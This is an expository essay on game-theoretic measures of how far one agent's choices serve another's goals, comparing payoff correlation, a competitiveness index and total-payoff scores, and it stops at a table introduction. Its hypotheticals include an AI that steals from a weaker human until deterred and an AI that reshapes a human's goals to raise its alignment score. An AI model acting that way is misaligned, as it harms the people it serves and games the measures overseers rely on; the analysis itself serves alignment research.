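# Measuring how much one agent's choices serve another agent's goals

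## What it means for one agent's choices to serve another's goals

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, or a piece of software. When two agents affect each other, one can serve the other's goals and get nothing back. A directed (or asymmetric) measure scores how far agent B's choices serve agent A, and this score may differ from the score of A towards B. A symmetric measure stays the same when the two agents swap places. Whether an AI serves a human is a question about one direction only, so the choice of measure matters a good deal.

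The sum-and-difference game is a very small example in which the two kinds of score differ. A human picks a number x and an AI picks a number y, each either 1 or 2. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. The human's payoff is x+y and the AI's is y−x. In each cell below, the human's payoff comes first.

| | AI picks y=1 | AI picks y=2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human picks x=1** | 2, 0 | 3, 1 |
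| **Human picks x=2** | 3, −1 | 4, 0 |

If the AI picks option 2 rather than option 1, its payoff and the human's both rise by 1, whatever the human does. If the human picks option 2 rather than option 1, the human's payoff rises by 1 but the AI's falls by 1, whatever the AI does. So when each cares only about its own payoff, the AI's choice helps the human and the human's choice hurts the AI.

The correlation between the two agents' payoffs, the usual measure of whether they rise and fall together, is exactly 0 in this game. If the roles are swapped, so that the AI picks x and gets x+y while the human picks y and gets y−x, the AI's preferred choice always lowers the human's payoff by 1. The correlation is still 0, because the four pairs of payoffs are the same except that the two numbers in each pair have switched places. Someone deciding whether to use this AI would want to know which of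 the two games it was playing, but couldn't learn that from the correlation.

### Some game theory

The grid above is a payoff table, which lists what each player gets for every combination of choices. A strategy is a player's way of choosing, either a single fixed choice or a mixed strategy, in which the player picks at random with set probabilities. When a player uses a mixed strategy, payoffs are averages weighted by those probabilities. If the human always picks 1 and the AI picks 2 three times out of four, the human can expect 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75, and the AI can expect 0.75.

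A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a particular strategy of the other player. A choice is dominant if it does better than the player's other choices no matter what the other player does. In the sum-and-difference game, picking 2 is dominant for both players. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. In this game, the equilibrium is for both players to pick 2, which gives payoffs of 4 and 0.

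Most games have no dominant choices. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a point from the other if the sides match, and loses a point if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

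Matching pennies is also the standard example of a constant-sum game, in which the two payoffs add up to the same total in every cell, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Common-payoff games are the opposite extreme, in which the two payoffs are equal in every cell. Two drivers who meet on a road with no traffic rules are roughly playing such a game, since both do well if they keep to the same side and badly if they don't. The sum-and-difference game belongs to neither class, because its totals are 2, 4, 2 and 4 and its two payoffs are never equal.

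Payoffs in game theory usually stand for utilities, whose scale comes from an agent's preferences among gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if these preferences meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. In the sum-and-difference game, the AI's worst payoff is −1 and its best is 1. A payoff of 0 is halfway between, which means the AI is indifferent between getting 0 for certain and tossing a fair coin for −1 or 1.

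Multiplying all of the AI's payoffs by 10 and adding 50 turns them into 40, 50 and 60. The middle outcome is still worth the same as a fair coin toss between the other two, so the new numbers describe the same preferences. Adding any constant or multiplying by any positive number leaves the preferences unchanged, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged.

We therefore can't infer from the payoffs alone that one unit of the AI's payoff equals one unit of the human's. Whether a game's payoffs have a constant sum also depends on how we scale them. Doubling only the first player's payoffs in matching pennies, for example, makes the totals vary without changing either player's preferences. The class of constant-sum games should therefore include every game that rescaling can make constant-sum.

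### The prisoner's dilemma

The other standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at the RAND Corporation began to study in 1950. Each player either cooperates or defects.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also includes a friendlier story about caps that fits these numbers exactly. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2, and both caps together at 3. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Both end up with 2 if they swap and 1 if they both keep their caps. If Rose gives and Bill keeps, Bill ends up with 3 and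 Rose with 0.

Defecting is dominant for both players, so the only equilibrium gives each player 1, even though both would prefer the outcome that gives each 2. The effect on the other player matters more here than the dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other player does, so the best choice for oneself is always the worst for the other.

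This game also shows why adding the two players' payoffs together can mislead. The highest total in the table is 4, when both cooperate. Multiplying A's payoffs by 10 doesn't change A's preferences, but it moves the highest total to the cell where A defects and B cooperates, with 30 for A and 0 for B. Someone who judged outcomes by the total would now recommend that A exploit B, only because the units changed.

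The prisoner's dilemma, unlike the sum-and-difference game, is symmetric, so swapping A and B leaves the payoff table unchanged. Service can still be one-sided. If A always cooperates and B always defects, A's choice gives B 3 instead of 1, while B's choice leaves A with 0 instead of 2. This asymmetry comes entirely from the players' choices, whereas the one in the sum-and-difference game is already in the payoffs. A score computed from the payoff table alone could in principle detect the asymmetry in the sum-and-difference game, but not the one between a steady cooperator and a steady defector.

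### Turner's question

In 2021, AI safety researcher Alex Turner asked other researchers how to measure the degree to which one agent's choices serve another's goals. Turner observed that people tend to regard players' incentives as maximally unaligned in constant-sum games and maximally aligned in common-payoff games. Most games lie in between. Turner asked what information one needs, beyond the payoff table of any two-player game, to calculate a number for how aligned the players are.

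Turner came to this question while supervising Jacob Stavrianos's research project on whether capable agents with different aims will end up competing for power. They had proved that in a constant-sum game, the players' power, roughly their ability to get what they want, adds up to a fixed total at every equilibrium. They suspected that this was an extreme case of a more general relation between alignment and the scarcity of power, and they needed a number for alignment to state that relation.

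Turner allowed for a game to have more than one such number, since the measure could depend on the strategies actually in play and on which player's alignment with the other is being measured. In Turner's example, one player always cooperates and the other always defects. It seems reasonable to call the cooperator aligned with the defector, but not to call the defector aligned with the cooperator.

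Several people proposed answers, and Turner accepted one by Vanessa Kosoy, which scores a choice by where it falls between the worst and the best the chooser could have done for the other player. One reader objected that Kosoy's formula measures how favourable a particular action is, whereas "aligned" describes agents or incentives. Another asked what property the number was supposed to measure, and Turner offered two candidates: how far one player's actions further the other's interests, and how far the two players' interests coincide. These are different properties, and people often use "aligned" to mean a third.

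### Coinciding interests, benefit and intent

There are three separate questions: whether A's and B's interests coincide, whether B's choice benefits A, and whether B is trying to benefit A. The answers can combine in many ways.

| Case | Do their interests coincide? | Does B's choice benefit A? | Is B trying to benefit A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-and-difference game: the AI (B) picks 2 only to raise its own payoff | In part | Yes | No |
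| Prisoner's dilemma: B cooperates out of concern for A | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Matching pennies: B guesses what A will show and loses on purpose, for A's sake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two drivers: B, thinking only of B's own safety, misjudges which side A will take | Yes | No | No |
| Shopping: B cares only about pleasing A, and buys apples when A prefers oranges | Yes | No, compared with buying oranges | Yes |

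Whether two agents' interests coincide can be assessed by comparing their payoffs, even before either has made a choice. With more than two parties, one must also specify whose interests are being compared. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies games in which several principals each delegate play to an agent. It measures how well each agent's payoffs match those of its own principal separately from how well the agents' payoffs match one another. Because raw utilities are not comparable, it standardises them first. Two assistants might each want exactly what their own employers want and still be in conflict with each other because their employers want incompatible things.

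Benefit depends on A's payoffs and on what B actually does. B's own payoffs matter only for predicting what B will choose, which is why the matching pennies case is possible. Some of those who replied to Turner thought it was impossible. They argued that payoffs in game theory represent what a player is trying to get, so a player who loses on purpose must have wanted to lose. The payoff table was therefore wrong, and the two players were never playing matching pennies. On this view, the payoffs already contain everything there is to know about alignment, and one reader took the correlation between the two players' payoffs as the measure. Turner took payoffs to be numbers for how good an outcome is for each player, without assuming that the player will pursue the highest one.

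Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, distinguishes two versions of the idea that players' choices reveal their payoffs. In the first, choices define payoffs because preference and choice are conceptually linked. In the second, an experimental procedure could determine a player's payoffs. Lehtinen argues that the first version is conceptually impossible in game theory and that the second is misleading.

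One argument for defining an agent's payoffs by its choices is that if an agent reliably acts against its supposed payoffs, it is hard to explain in what sense they are its payoffs. But this difficulty concerns B's payoffs, and we can work out whether B's choice benefits A without knowing them. This helps when B is an AI whose goals we can't observe directly. The dispute is harder to avoid for A's payoffs, which we do need to know. If a human's choices defined their payoffs, people could never choose against their own interests, and an AI that encouraged someone's worst habits would count as serving them well.

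The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines "alignment" in terms of intent. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In his example, an assistant who goes out to buy apples, believing that the operator likes them, is aligned even if the operator really prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what the operator wants but is mistaken about what that is. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned in Christiano's sense.

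Intent does not require shared goals either. A hired worker may try hard to do what an employer wants for the wages, without caring what the employer does with the results. Intent is also the hardest of the three to define, and Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what counts as a motive in an AI system. Its motives may differ from the objective its developers trained it on, just as people do not generally try to maximise their number of descendants even though evolution selected their ancestors for reproductive success. It is also unclear what "what the operator wants" refers to.

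Whether the assistant's choice benefited the operator depends on the baseline, which is the alternative choice or policy we compare it with. In the shopping case, the apples are worse than the oranges the operator could have had, but better than an empty kitchen. The baseline is obvious in the sum-and-difference game, where the AI has only one alternative to any choice it makes, but an assistant in a supermarket has thousands of alternatives.

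## Deciding what the measure must respond to

Before choosing a formula, we need to decide which changes in a situation should change the score. Turner, who posed the question, wanted the score to depend on strategies and direction and to have a fixed range, with constant-sum games at the bottom and common-payoff games at the top. Turner also wanted it to stay the same if someone rescales either player's payoffs, for example by adding 3 to all of them or halving them.

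Turner also wondered whether the score should use only the players' rankings of gambles and ignore the sizes of the payoffs, but later called this point confused. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a ranking of gambles already fixes the payoffs up to rescaling, so requiring this would add almost nothing.

Two of the other conditions conflict. A player who loses on purpose at matching pennies does the best possible thing for the other player, so a score that depends on strategies should be high. But matching pennies is a constant-sum game, and constant-sum games are supposed to get the lowest score. The discussion of Kosoy's answer resolved this in favour of strategies, because a player can serve the other perfectly even in a constant-sum game, and the lowest score follows only if we also assume that the player plays to win.

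Stavrianos and Turner call a metric global if it depends only on the game, and local if it also depends on the players' strategies. Adding a rule that picks strategies for every game, such as "assume a Nash equilibrium", turns a local metric into a global one. In the prisoner's dilemma, that rule always picks mutual defection, so the resulting score does not reflect the choice of a player who cooperates.

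Anyone judging a particular AI therefore needs a local metric, but a single choice in a single game is weak evidence about an AI. As the reader who objected to Kosoy's formula pointed out, we want an AI that acts well across a wide range of situations. In practice, someone has to choose a set of situations and average over them. If we instead treated everything the AI will ever face as one enormous game, with its whole program as its strategy, a high score would mean only that the AI's behaviour is good for us overall, which we could say without game theory.

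### What payoffs record

The disputed meaning of payoffs also determines whether a payoff table leaves anything for a local metric to measure. If payoffs are utilities, as some who replied to Turner held, they already include everything that motivates a player, such as sympathy, spite or concern for reputation. If they record only how good outcomes are, as Turner held, how the player responds is a separate fact. One participant pointed out that if the numbers are only raw inputs, such as money, the table contains no information about alignment, which depends entirely on how each player turns both players' payoffs into a goal.

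De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, expresses this last idea mathematically. Each player receives an objective payoff but tries to maximise a subjective payoff, which is a weighted sum of everyone's objective payoffs. A player puts a positive weight on those it favours and a negative weight on those it wants to harm. A's weight on B may differ from B's weight on A.

Suppose B always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and A always defects. Cooperating lowers B's payoff by 1 and raises A's by 2, so it makes sense for B if B gives A's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own. With equal weights, B's subjective payoffs are as follows.

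| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4 | 3 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 2 |

Cooperating is now dominant for B, so on the first view the two players were never in a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing B's old payoffs with the new ones raises the correlation between the players' payoffs from −0.8 to about 0.32, although neither player has acted differently.

B's behaviour alone doesn't justify the new table. Lehtinen quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore on experiments in which about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Those who cooperate may care about the other player, or they may be unconsciously following a social norm that suits repeated dealings. The two explanations fit the data equally well, but subjects' behaviour changes markedly as they gain experience, so a table based on the first explanation would predict their later choices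 badly.

The two sides agree on how far B serves A. A defects, as both sides would expect, so neither has a reason to rewrite A's payoffs, and B's cooperation gives A 3 instead of 1 on either view. They disagree about what A does to B. A's defection lowers B's objective payoff from 2 to 0, but with equal weights it lowers B's subjective payoff only from 4 to 3. If B cared three times as much about A as about itself, A's defection would raise B's subjective payoff from 8 to 9, so on the first view A would be serving B by exploiting it.

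This is a bad result if B is a human and A is an AI, because a person devoted to an AI companion would count as well served whenever the companion took advantage of them. Turner's reading is therefore safer for the human's payoffs. These payoffs can still include concern for other people, such as the human's children, but a sacrifice alone is not enough evidence of that concern.

There is another reason not to infer the human's payoffs from the human's choices. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, points out that the prisoner's dilemma represents each player as preferring the outcomes in which the other cooperates. Players can't reveal this preference through their own moves, since the other player chooses whether to cooperate. Lehtinen repeats Hausman's example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which Darcy can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth but not whether she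 accepts.

A score of how well the AI serves the human depends on the human's preferences about the AI's choices. In the sum-and-difference game, the human's payoff is x+y and the human picks x=2. If the payoff were x−y instead, the human would still pick x=2, but the AI's choice of y=2 would now hurt the human. We can't tell which payoff is correct by watching the human play. We would have to ask the human, or offer them a direct choice between the outcomes outside the game.

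### Six tests

Each test below changes one thing about a situation. The middle column gives the answer when we're measuring how much an AI's choices serve a human, and the last column gives a question that would have a different answer.

| Change | Should the score move? | Question with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two agents | It must be able to | Do their interests coincide? |
| Rescale one agent's payoffs | No | Does the choice raise a group's total payoff? |
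| Add an option nobody would choose | Only if the option is better for the human than what the AI does | How much harm could the AI do? |
| Shrink the stakes of the AI's choice | Yes, towards zero | Is the AI trying to help? |
| Change the balance of power | Yes, if the AI's behaviour changes | Would the AI act this way if it had nothing to fear? |
| Change the human's goals to fit the AI | Not upwards, if the AI caused the change | Do their interests coincide now? |

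**Swapping the agents.** A measure of service must be able to give the two agents in the sum-and-difference game different scores, because only the AI's preferred choice helps the other agent. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a similarly one-sided relation that people usually want with an advanced AI, in which the AI is supposed to pursue human goals but humans need not take the AI's goals into account.

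One participant in the 2021 thread proposed that a directed score in the prisoner's dilemma should be 1 for a player who cooperates and 0 for a player who defects, whatever the other does. Another objected that alignment means acting in both players' interests at once. On that view, no pair of strategies should get the top score, because no outcome fully satisfies both players. This condition is reasonable for a measure of how well the two do together, but it would deny the top score to a player who does everything possible for the other.

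If we multiply all the human's payoffs by 10, the AI's choice adds 10 to the human's payoff instead of 1, but the AI is no more helpful than before, so the measure should not change. The definition of the prisoner's dilemma is already unaffected by this kind of rescaling. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the definition compares each player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs, so it doesn't need a common scale for both players.

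Adding up a group's payoffs requires a common scale. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* therefore requires measures of individuals to stay the same under any rescaling that preserves individual preferences, but requires measures of a group to stay the same only under changes that preserve the group's preferences. Suppose two assistants choose between a plan worth 3 to the first employer and 0 to the second, and a plan worth 0 to the first and 2 to the second. The first plan has the higher total for the employers. If the second assistant's payoffs are double its employer's, the assistants' own totals are 3 and 4, so they will choose the second plan if they maximise their total. The employers then get a total of 2 instead of 3, even though each assistant has the same preferences as its employer.

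**Adding an unused option.** Suppose the AI in the sum-and-difference game has a third option, which leaves both agents with −100 whatever the human does. The AI would never choose it, but the correlation between the payoffs rises from 0 to more than 0.99. A score that places the AI's choice on a scale from the worst available option to the best also fails. If the AI picks y=1, the less helpful of its original options, its score rises from 0 to about 0.99 because the new option is much worse.

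Stavrianos and Turner found a similar problem in a global metric of their own. Adding an implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as a lottery win, could change the metric's value drastically. They thought global metrics in general would have this problem, since you can't tell which outcomes are plausible without the players' strategies.

The measure should still count some unused options. If the assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, and the shop sells oranges, the oranges count against its choice even if it would never have bought them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* goes further and counts all outcomes, however unlikely, when it compares two players' preferences. It does so because it aims to measure preferences separately from skill, and which outcomes occur depends partly on how skilfully the players pursue what they want.

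Similar tests apply to measures of power. De Luca reports that Görlach and Motz require their measure of bargaining power to stay the same when one adds irrelevant preferences to the set considered. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) requires that adding a goal a person has no chance of reaching leaves that person's power unchanged.

Suppose the stakes of the AI's choice shrink, so that the human's payoff is x + y/100. Picking 2 is still better for the human, but it now adds only 0.01 to their payoff. If an assistant makes 99 choices like this and one that lowers the human's payoff by 10, then 99% of its choices are helpful and the human is still 9.01 worse off. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) treats alignment, which it defines as a correlation between two agents' objectives, and stakes as separate quantities. Reporting both is better than reporting the correlation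 alone, which doesn't measure how much depends on the choice.

This test is consistent with the one about rescaling, because rescaling multiplies everything the human cares about, while this test shrinks only the AI's part. We could express the AI's effect as a share of the human's range of payoffs. In the original game, the human's payoff runs from 2 to 4 and the AI controls half of that range, compared with about 1% in the new game.

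But the range depends on options that nobody would choose. With the −100 option from the previous test, it runs from −100 to 4, and the AI's original choice also appears to matter by only about 1%. We can avoid this by comparing the AI's effect with a benchmark from outside the game, such as the value to the human of one hour saved. That comparison doesn't change under rescaling or depend on which other options exist.

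### The AI that stops stealing

One reply to Turner gave an example in which power changes but goals do not. An AI is much stronger than a human, and each can try to steal from the other. If the AI steals, the human loses 10 and the AI gains 2. If the human steals, the AI kills the human, which counts as −100 for the human. So the human does nothing and the AI steals.

Now suppose the human becomes as powerful as the AI and can steal on the same terms. Adding the effects of the two thefts gives the following payoffs, with the human's first.

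| | AI refrains | AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Human refrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| **Human steals** | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round, whatever the human does, the AI still gains 2 by stealing. The example assumes that both follow a decision theory on which agents who reason alike should expect to choose alike. The AI therefore compares 0 with −8 and refrains. Repeated play could also deter a more conventional AI from stealing, because the human could punish a theft in the next round.

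When the AI refrains from stealing, the human is 10 better off than if it stole, but no better off than with no AI, since the human gets 0 either way. I would not call that service, because the AI has only stopped doing harm. A score of the AI's effect on the human should still rise, from −10 to 0 if the baseline is no AI.

The person who proposed the example concluded instead that the score should depend on what the AI wants and ignore the reasoning that leads it to cooperate. They thought it would be odd to say that the AI had become aligned with the human when only the human's power had changed. This is right for a score of the AI's goals. But people also serve others for wages or out of fear, and leaving this out of a score of service would misdescribe what the human is getting.

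The difference between an AI's goals and its circumstances matters a great deal for predicting its behaviour. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that humans end up better off than they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them. Leverage can come from the AI's dependence on what humans supply, or from the harm humans can do to it if bargaining fails. It also argues that both kinds of leverage will become insufficient as AI grows more capable. In the stealing example, the human relies entirely on the threat of retaliation. If the human loses the power to retaliate again, the AI goes back to stealing and the score returns to −10. Anyone who wants to know how such an AI will behave later should also score it in situations where the human can't retaliate.

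### Changing the human's goals

The last test is easiest to see in the sum-and-difference game with the roles swapped, where the AI's preferred choice, x=2, lowers the human's payoff by 1. Suppose the AI persuades the human to like high values of x, so that the human's payoff changes from y−x to y+x. The human's payoff now equals the AI's in every cell, so the correlation between the two has risen from 0 to 1, even though the AI still picks x=2.

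If the score uses only the human's new payoffs, the AI can raise it by changing the human instead of its own choices. This is a practical problem for any AI that has to infer what people want. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* discusses Stuart Russell's proposal to train AI to infer human goals and help people achieve them, and notes that those goals are neither clear nor stable. An AI scored on how well it matches those goals could score just as well by moving them closer to what it was already doing.

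The measure shouldn't always use the old goals either. Someone who takes up the piano at an assistant's suggestion may come to love it, even if they would once have called the lessons a waste of time. When the AI has influenced the change in goals, it is better to compute the score with both the old and the new ones. A high score on only the goals that the AI brought about is poor evidence that it served the person. When the AI had nothing to do with the change, the measure should use the new goals, so an assistant that keeps buying apples after its operator has stopped liking them should get a lower score.

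## What payoff correlation and other symmetric scores can and cannot show

Payoff correlation fails two of these tests outright, the ones for swapping the agents and adding an unused option. Other symmetric scores have similar faults. With some extra information, though, we can still use a symmetric score to put an upper limit on how much a person could lose by relying on an AI.

### Payoff correlation step by step

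In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's average payoff over the four outcomes is 1.5. The table shows how far each payoff is from that average.

| Outcome | A's payoff minus 1.5 | B's payoff minus 1.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| Both defect | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

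The average of the last column, the covariance, is −1. Each player's variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 0.25)/4 = 1.25. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which is −1/1.25 = −0.8. Multiplying A's payoffs by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by 10, so the correlation doesn't change and passes the rescaling test.

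In the sum-and-difference game, the human's payoff differs from its average only in cells where the AI's payoff equals its own average. The product of the two differences is therefore 0 in every cell, which makes the correlation 0. This happens because the AI's choice moves the payoffs in the same direction, the human's choice moves them in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel out. So a correlation of 0 doesn't always mean that two quantities are unrelated.

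Jonas Moss, who took part in the 2021 discussion, objected that this calculation gives all four outcomes equal weight, as if both players tossed coins. In *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, Stavrianos and Turner consider weighting the outcomes by how often they occur. If the players defect with probabilities p and q, the covariance in the prisoner's dilemma is −2 × [p(1−p) + q(1−q)]. This is −1 when both players toss coins and 0 whenever each player sticks to a single choice. Two players who always cooperate therefore get the same score as a pair in which one always cooperates and the other always defects. The correlation is undefined in these cases because the variances are also 0.

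### Splitting a game into conflict and common interest

*An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games* (Demuynck, Seel and Tran, 2022) splits any game into a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. With two players, the common-interest part gives both players the average of their two payoffs in each cell, and the zero-sum part gives each player their own payoff minus that average. The prisoner's dilemma splits as follows.

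| Outcome | Payoffs | Zero-sum part | Common-interest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 3 | −1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An earlier version of the article, *Measuring Competitiveness and Cooperativeness* (2019), describes the index as rising with the share of the variation in payoffs that the zero-sum part captures. To compute it, we subtract each player's average payoff from that player's payoffs. If a and b are the results for the two players in a given cell, then

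index = [sum of (a − b)²] / [2 × sum of (a² + b²)]

where both sums run over all the cells. The index is 0 when the players' interests coincide completely and 1 in a zero-sum game. For the prisoner's dilemma it is 18/20 = 0.9, and for the sum-and-difference game it is 4/8 = 0.5.

The split is more informative than the index. In the sum-and-difference game, the common-interest part gives y to both agents, and the zero-sum part gives x to the human and −x to the AI. The AI therefore controls all the common interest, and the human controls all the conflict. When the agents swap roles, the AI controls the conflict instead. The index is 0.5 in both versions because it depends only on the sizes of the two parts, not on who controls them.

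The index is closely related to correlation. Expanding the square in the formula gives

index = 1/2 − covariance / (sum of the two variances)

and when the two variances are equal, this simplifies to (1 − correlation)/2. The prisoner's dilemma and the sum-and-difference game both have equal variances, so for them the index tells us nothing that the correlation didn't.

When the variances of the two players' payoffs differ, the index depends on the units. Doubling one player's payoffs in matching pennies lowers the index from 1 to 0.9, and multiplying A's payoffs by 10 in the prisoner's dilemma lowers it from 0.9 to about 0.58. Anyone using the index to compare games with different kinds of payoffs should standardise the payoffs first, which turns the index back into a version of the correlation.

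### Does the index predict cooperation?

The index is meant to show how hard it is for players to reach a cooperative outcome when they can't pay each other. Demuynck and colleagues illustrate this with three games that have the same "coco value", an older solution that assumes players will maximise their total payoff and then divide it using side payments. The coco value gives the first player 95 and the second 145 in all three games, but the index differs. In one game, the second player always gets exactly 50 more than the first, so they agree about which outcome is best and the index is 0. In another, individual payoffs vary by hundreds while the total only varies between 160 and 240, and the index is 0.997. The remaining game has an index of 0.514.

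The index also gives sensible results in public goods games, where each player divides one unit of money between themselves and a common pot, and every unit in the pot pays some amount to every player. By this index, the game is less competitive when that amount is higher. With four players, the index is about 0.89 when each player receives 0.4 per unit in the pot, and about 0.43 when each receives 0.75.

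Demuynck and colleagues report that lower values of the index go with more cooperative behaviour in experiments on several well-known kinds of games. One is a contest in which two players each divide 20 units between production and fighting. The units spent on production determine their joint output, and how they share it depends on the units spent on fighting. In the experiment, players spent more on fighting when fighting was more decisive. The reported index also rises, from 0.236 to 0.433. The paper's calculation uses an average payoff of 2.5, but the correct average is 50 because the joint output averages 100. Correcting this gives about 0.40 and 0.62, so the more decisive contest still counts as more competitive.

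Maggian and Spinola (2024) ran a more direct test in *Spillover effects of cooperative behaviour when switching tasks*. In their experiment, 240 people in Venice played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with randomly changing partners. One version was the dilemma above with all payoffs multiplied by 10, which has an index of 0.9. The other raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 20 to 29, which lowers the index to about 0.7. The table shows how often players cooperated in the game they played first.

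| Rounds | Index 0.9 | Index 0.7 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 55% | 60% | 0.514 |
| First five rounds | 31% | 48% | 0.042 |
| All rounds | 15% | 24% | 0.053 |

This is moderate support for the index, because the change from 20 to 29 also cut the gain from defecting against a cooperator from 10 to 1, and a theory about temptation alone would have predicted the same result. But the index doesn't track temptation in general. In a collection of earlier experiments that Demuynck and colleagues examined, its correlation was −0.01 with a standard measure of temptation and 0.64 with a measure of how much a player risks by cooperating.

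Maggian and Spinola also showed half their participants the same games already split into their zero-sum and common-interest parts. In the more competitive game, seeing the split raised cooperation by about 14 percentage points in the first round and 10 points over the first five, although the evidence for both effects is weak. It made almost no difference over all rounds. If the early effect is real, no score computed from the payoff table can account for it, because both groups had the same payoffs.

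### Outcomes that nobody reaches

An index of a game's competitiveness can be quite accurate about the whole payoff table and still mislead us about what will happen. In this game, the human picks T or B and the AI picks L or R.

| | AI picks L | AI picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Human picks T** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Human picks B** | −10, 10 | −8, 8 |

T is dominant for the human and L is dominant for the AI, so they each get 2. Given that the human picks T, the AI has done the best it could for the human. But the correlation is about −0.99 and the index is about 0.97, which makes the game look like almost pure conflict. Nearly all of this apparent conflict comes from the bottom row, which the human has no reason to choose. Turner objected to correlation on the same grounds in 2021.

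The opposite mistake is also possible, and it is more dangerous for someone judging an AI.

| | AI picks L | AI picks R |
|---|---|---|
| **Human picks T** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Human picks B** | −10, −8 | −8, −10 |

Here the correlation is about 0.96, because both agents do badly in the bottom row. The human's choice of row accounts for most of the variation in both payoffs. But L is dominant for the AI, and it lowers the human's payoff by 1 if the human picks T and by 2 if the human picks B.

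Weighting the outcomes by how often they occur doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agents in the first of these two tables usually make their dominant choices. If only the AI occasionally slips, the outcomes are (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the correlation is 1. If only the human does, the outcomes are (2, 2) and (−10, 10), and the correlation is −1. If both slip 1% of the time, the correlation is about −0.98, since the human's slips have much larger effects. The correlation changes sign even though the AI nearly always picks L in all three cases.

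Another remedy is to delete dominated choices before computing the score. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) does this in a model of two debaters, then computes the rank correlation of their payoffs, which uses only the order of the payoffs. But the score is undefined if each player has only one choice left. That happens in both tables above, even though behaviour is easiest to predict in games with dominant choices.

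If we delete only the human's dominated choice, B, the correlation is 1 in the game where the AI helps and −1 in the game where it hurts. These values are sensible, but the score is now directed, because we held the human's choice fixed and varied only the AI's.

### Scores based on the total payoff

Some proposals from the 2021 discussion start from the players' total payoff. Stavrianos and Turner observe that the players' actual total can't exceed the best possible total, which can't exceed the sum of each player's own best payoff. When both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, these three numbers are 2, 4 and 6. The gap between 2 and 4 is a failure to coordinate, while the gap between 4 and 6 exists because A and B can't both get 3, however well they coordinate.

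They use the negative of this second gap as a measure of alignment. It is −2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in any common-payoff game. The score is also 0 whenever some outcome is best for both players, even if their interests otherwise differ. For example, it is 0 when the possible outcomes are (10, 10), (5, 0) and (0, 5), although the players rank the last two differently. The score also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Multiplying A's payoffs by 10 in the prisoner's dilemma changes the score from −2 to −3.

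Moss's coefficient takes the players' choices into account. It places their expected total on a scale from the lowest possible total (0) to the sum of their individual best payoffs (1):

coefficient = (expected total − lowest total) / (sum of individual bests − lowest total)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest total payoff is 2, and the players' best individual payoffs add up to 6. The coefficient is 1/2 if both cooperate, 1/4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. It never reaches 1 in this game, as Moss intended.

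The coefficient gives one number for the pair, which stays the same if the two players swap both their strategies and their payoffs. For example, when only one player cooperates, it is 1/4 whichever player that is. Moss denied that the coefficient is symmetric, on the grounds that swapping only the strategies can change it when the players' payoffs differ, but it still can't show which player is serving the other.

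In the sum-and-difference game, the two players' payoffs add up to 2y, so the coefficient depends only on who picks y. When the AI picks x, choosing 2 instead of 1 moves 1 unit of payoff from the human to the AI but doesn't change the coefficient.

The next table compares these scores across the games. Moss's coefficient assumes that both agents make their dominant choices. The last column shows how the AI's dominant choice changes the human's payoff, given what the human picks. In the prisoner's dilemma, A is the human and B is the AI.

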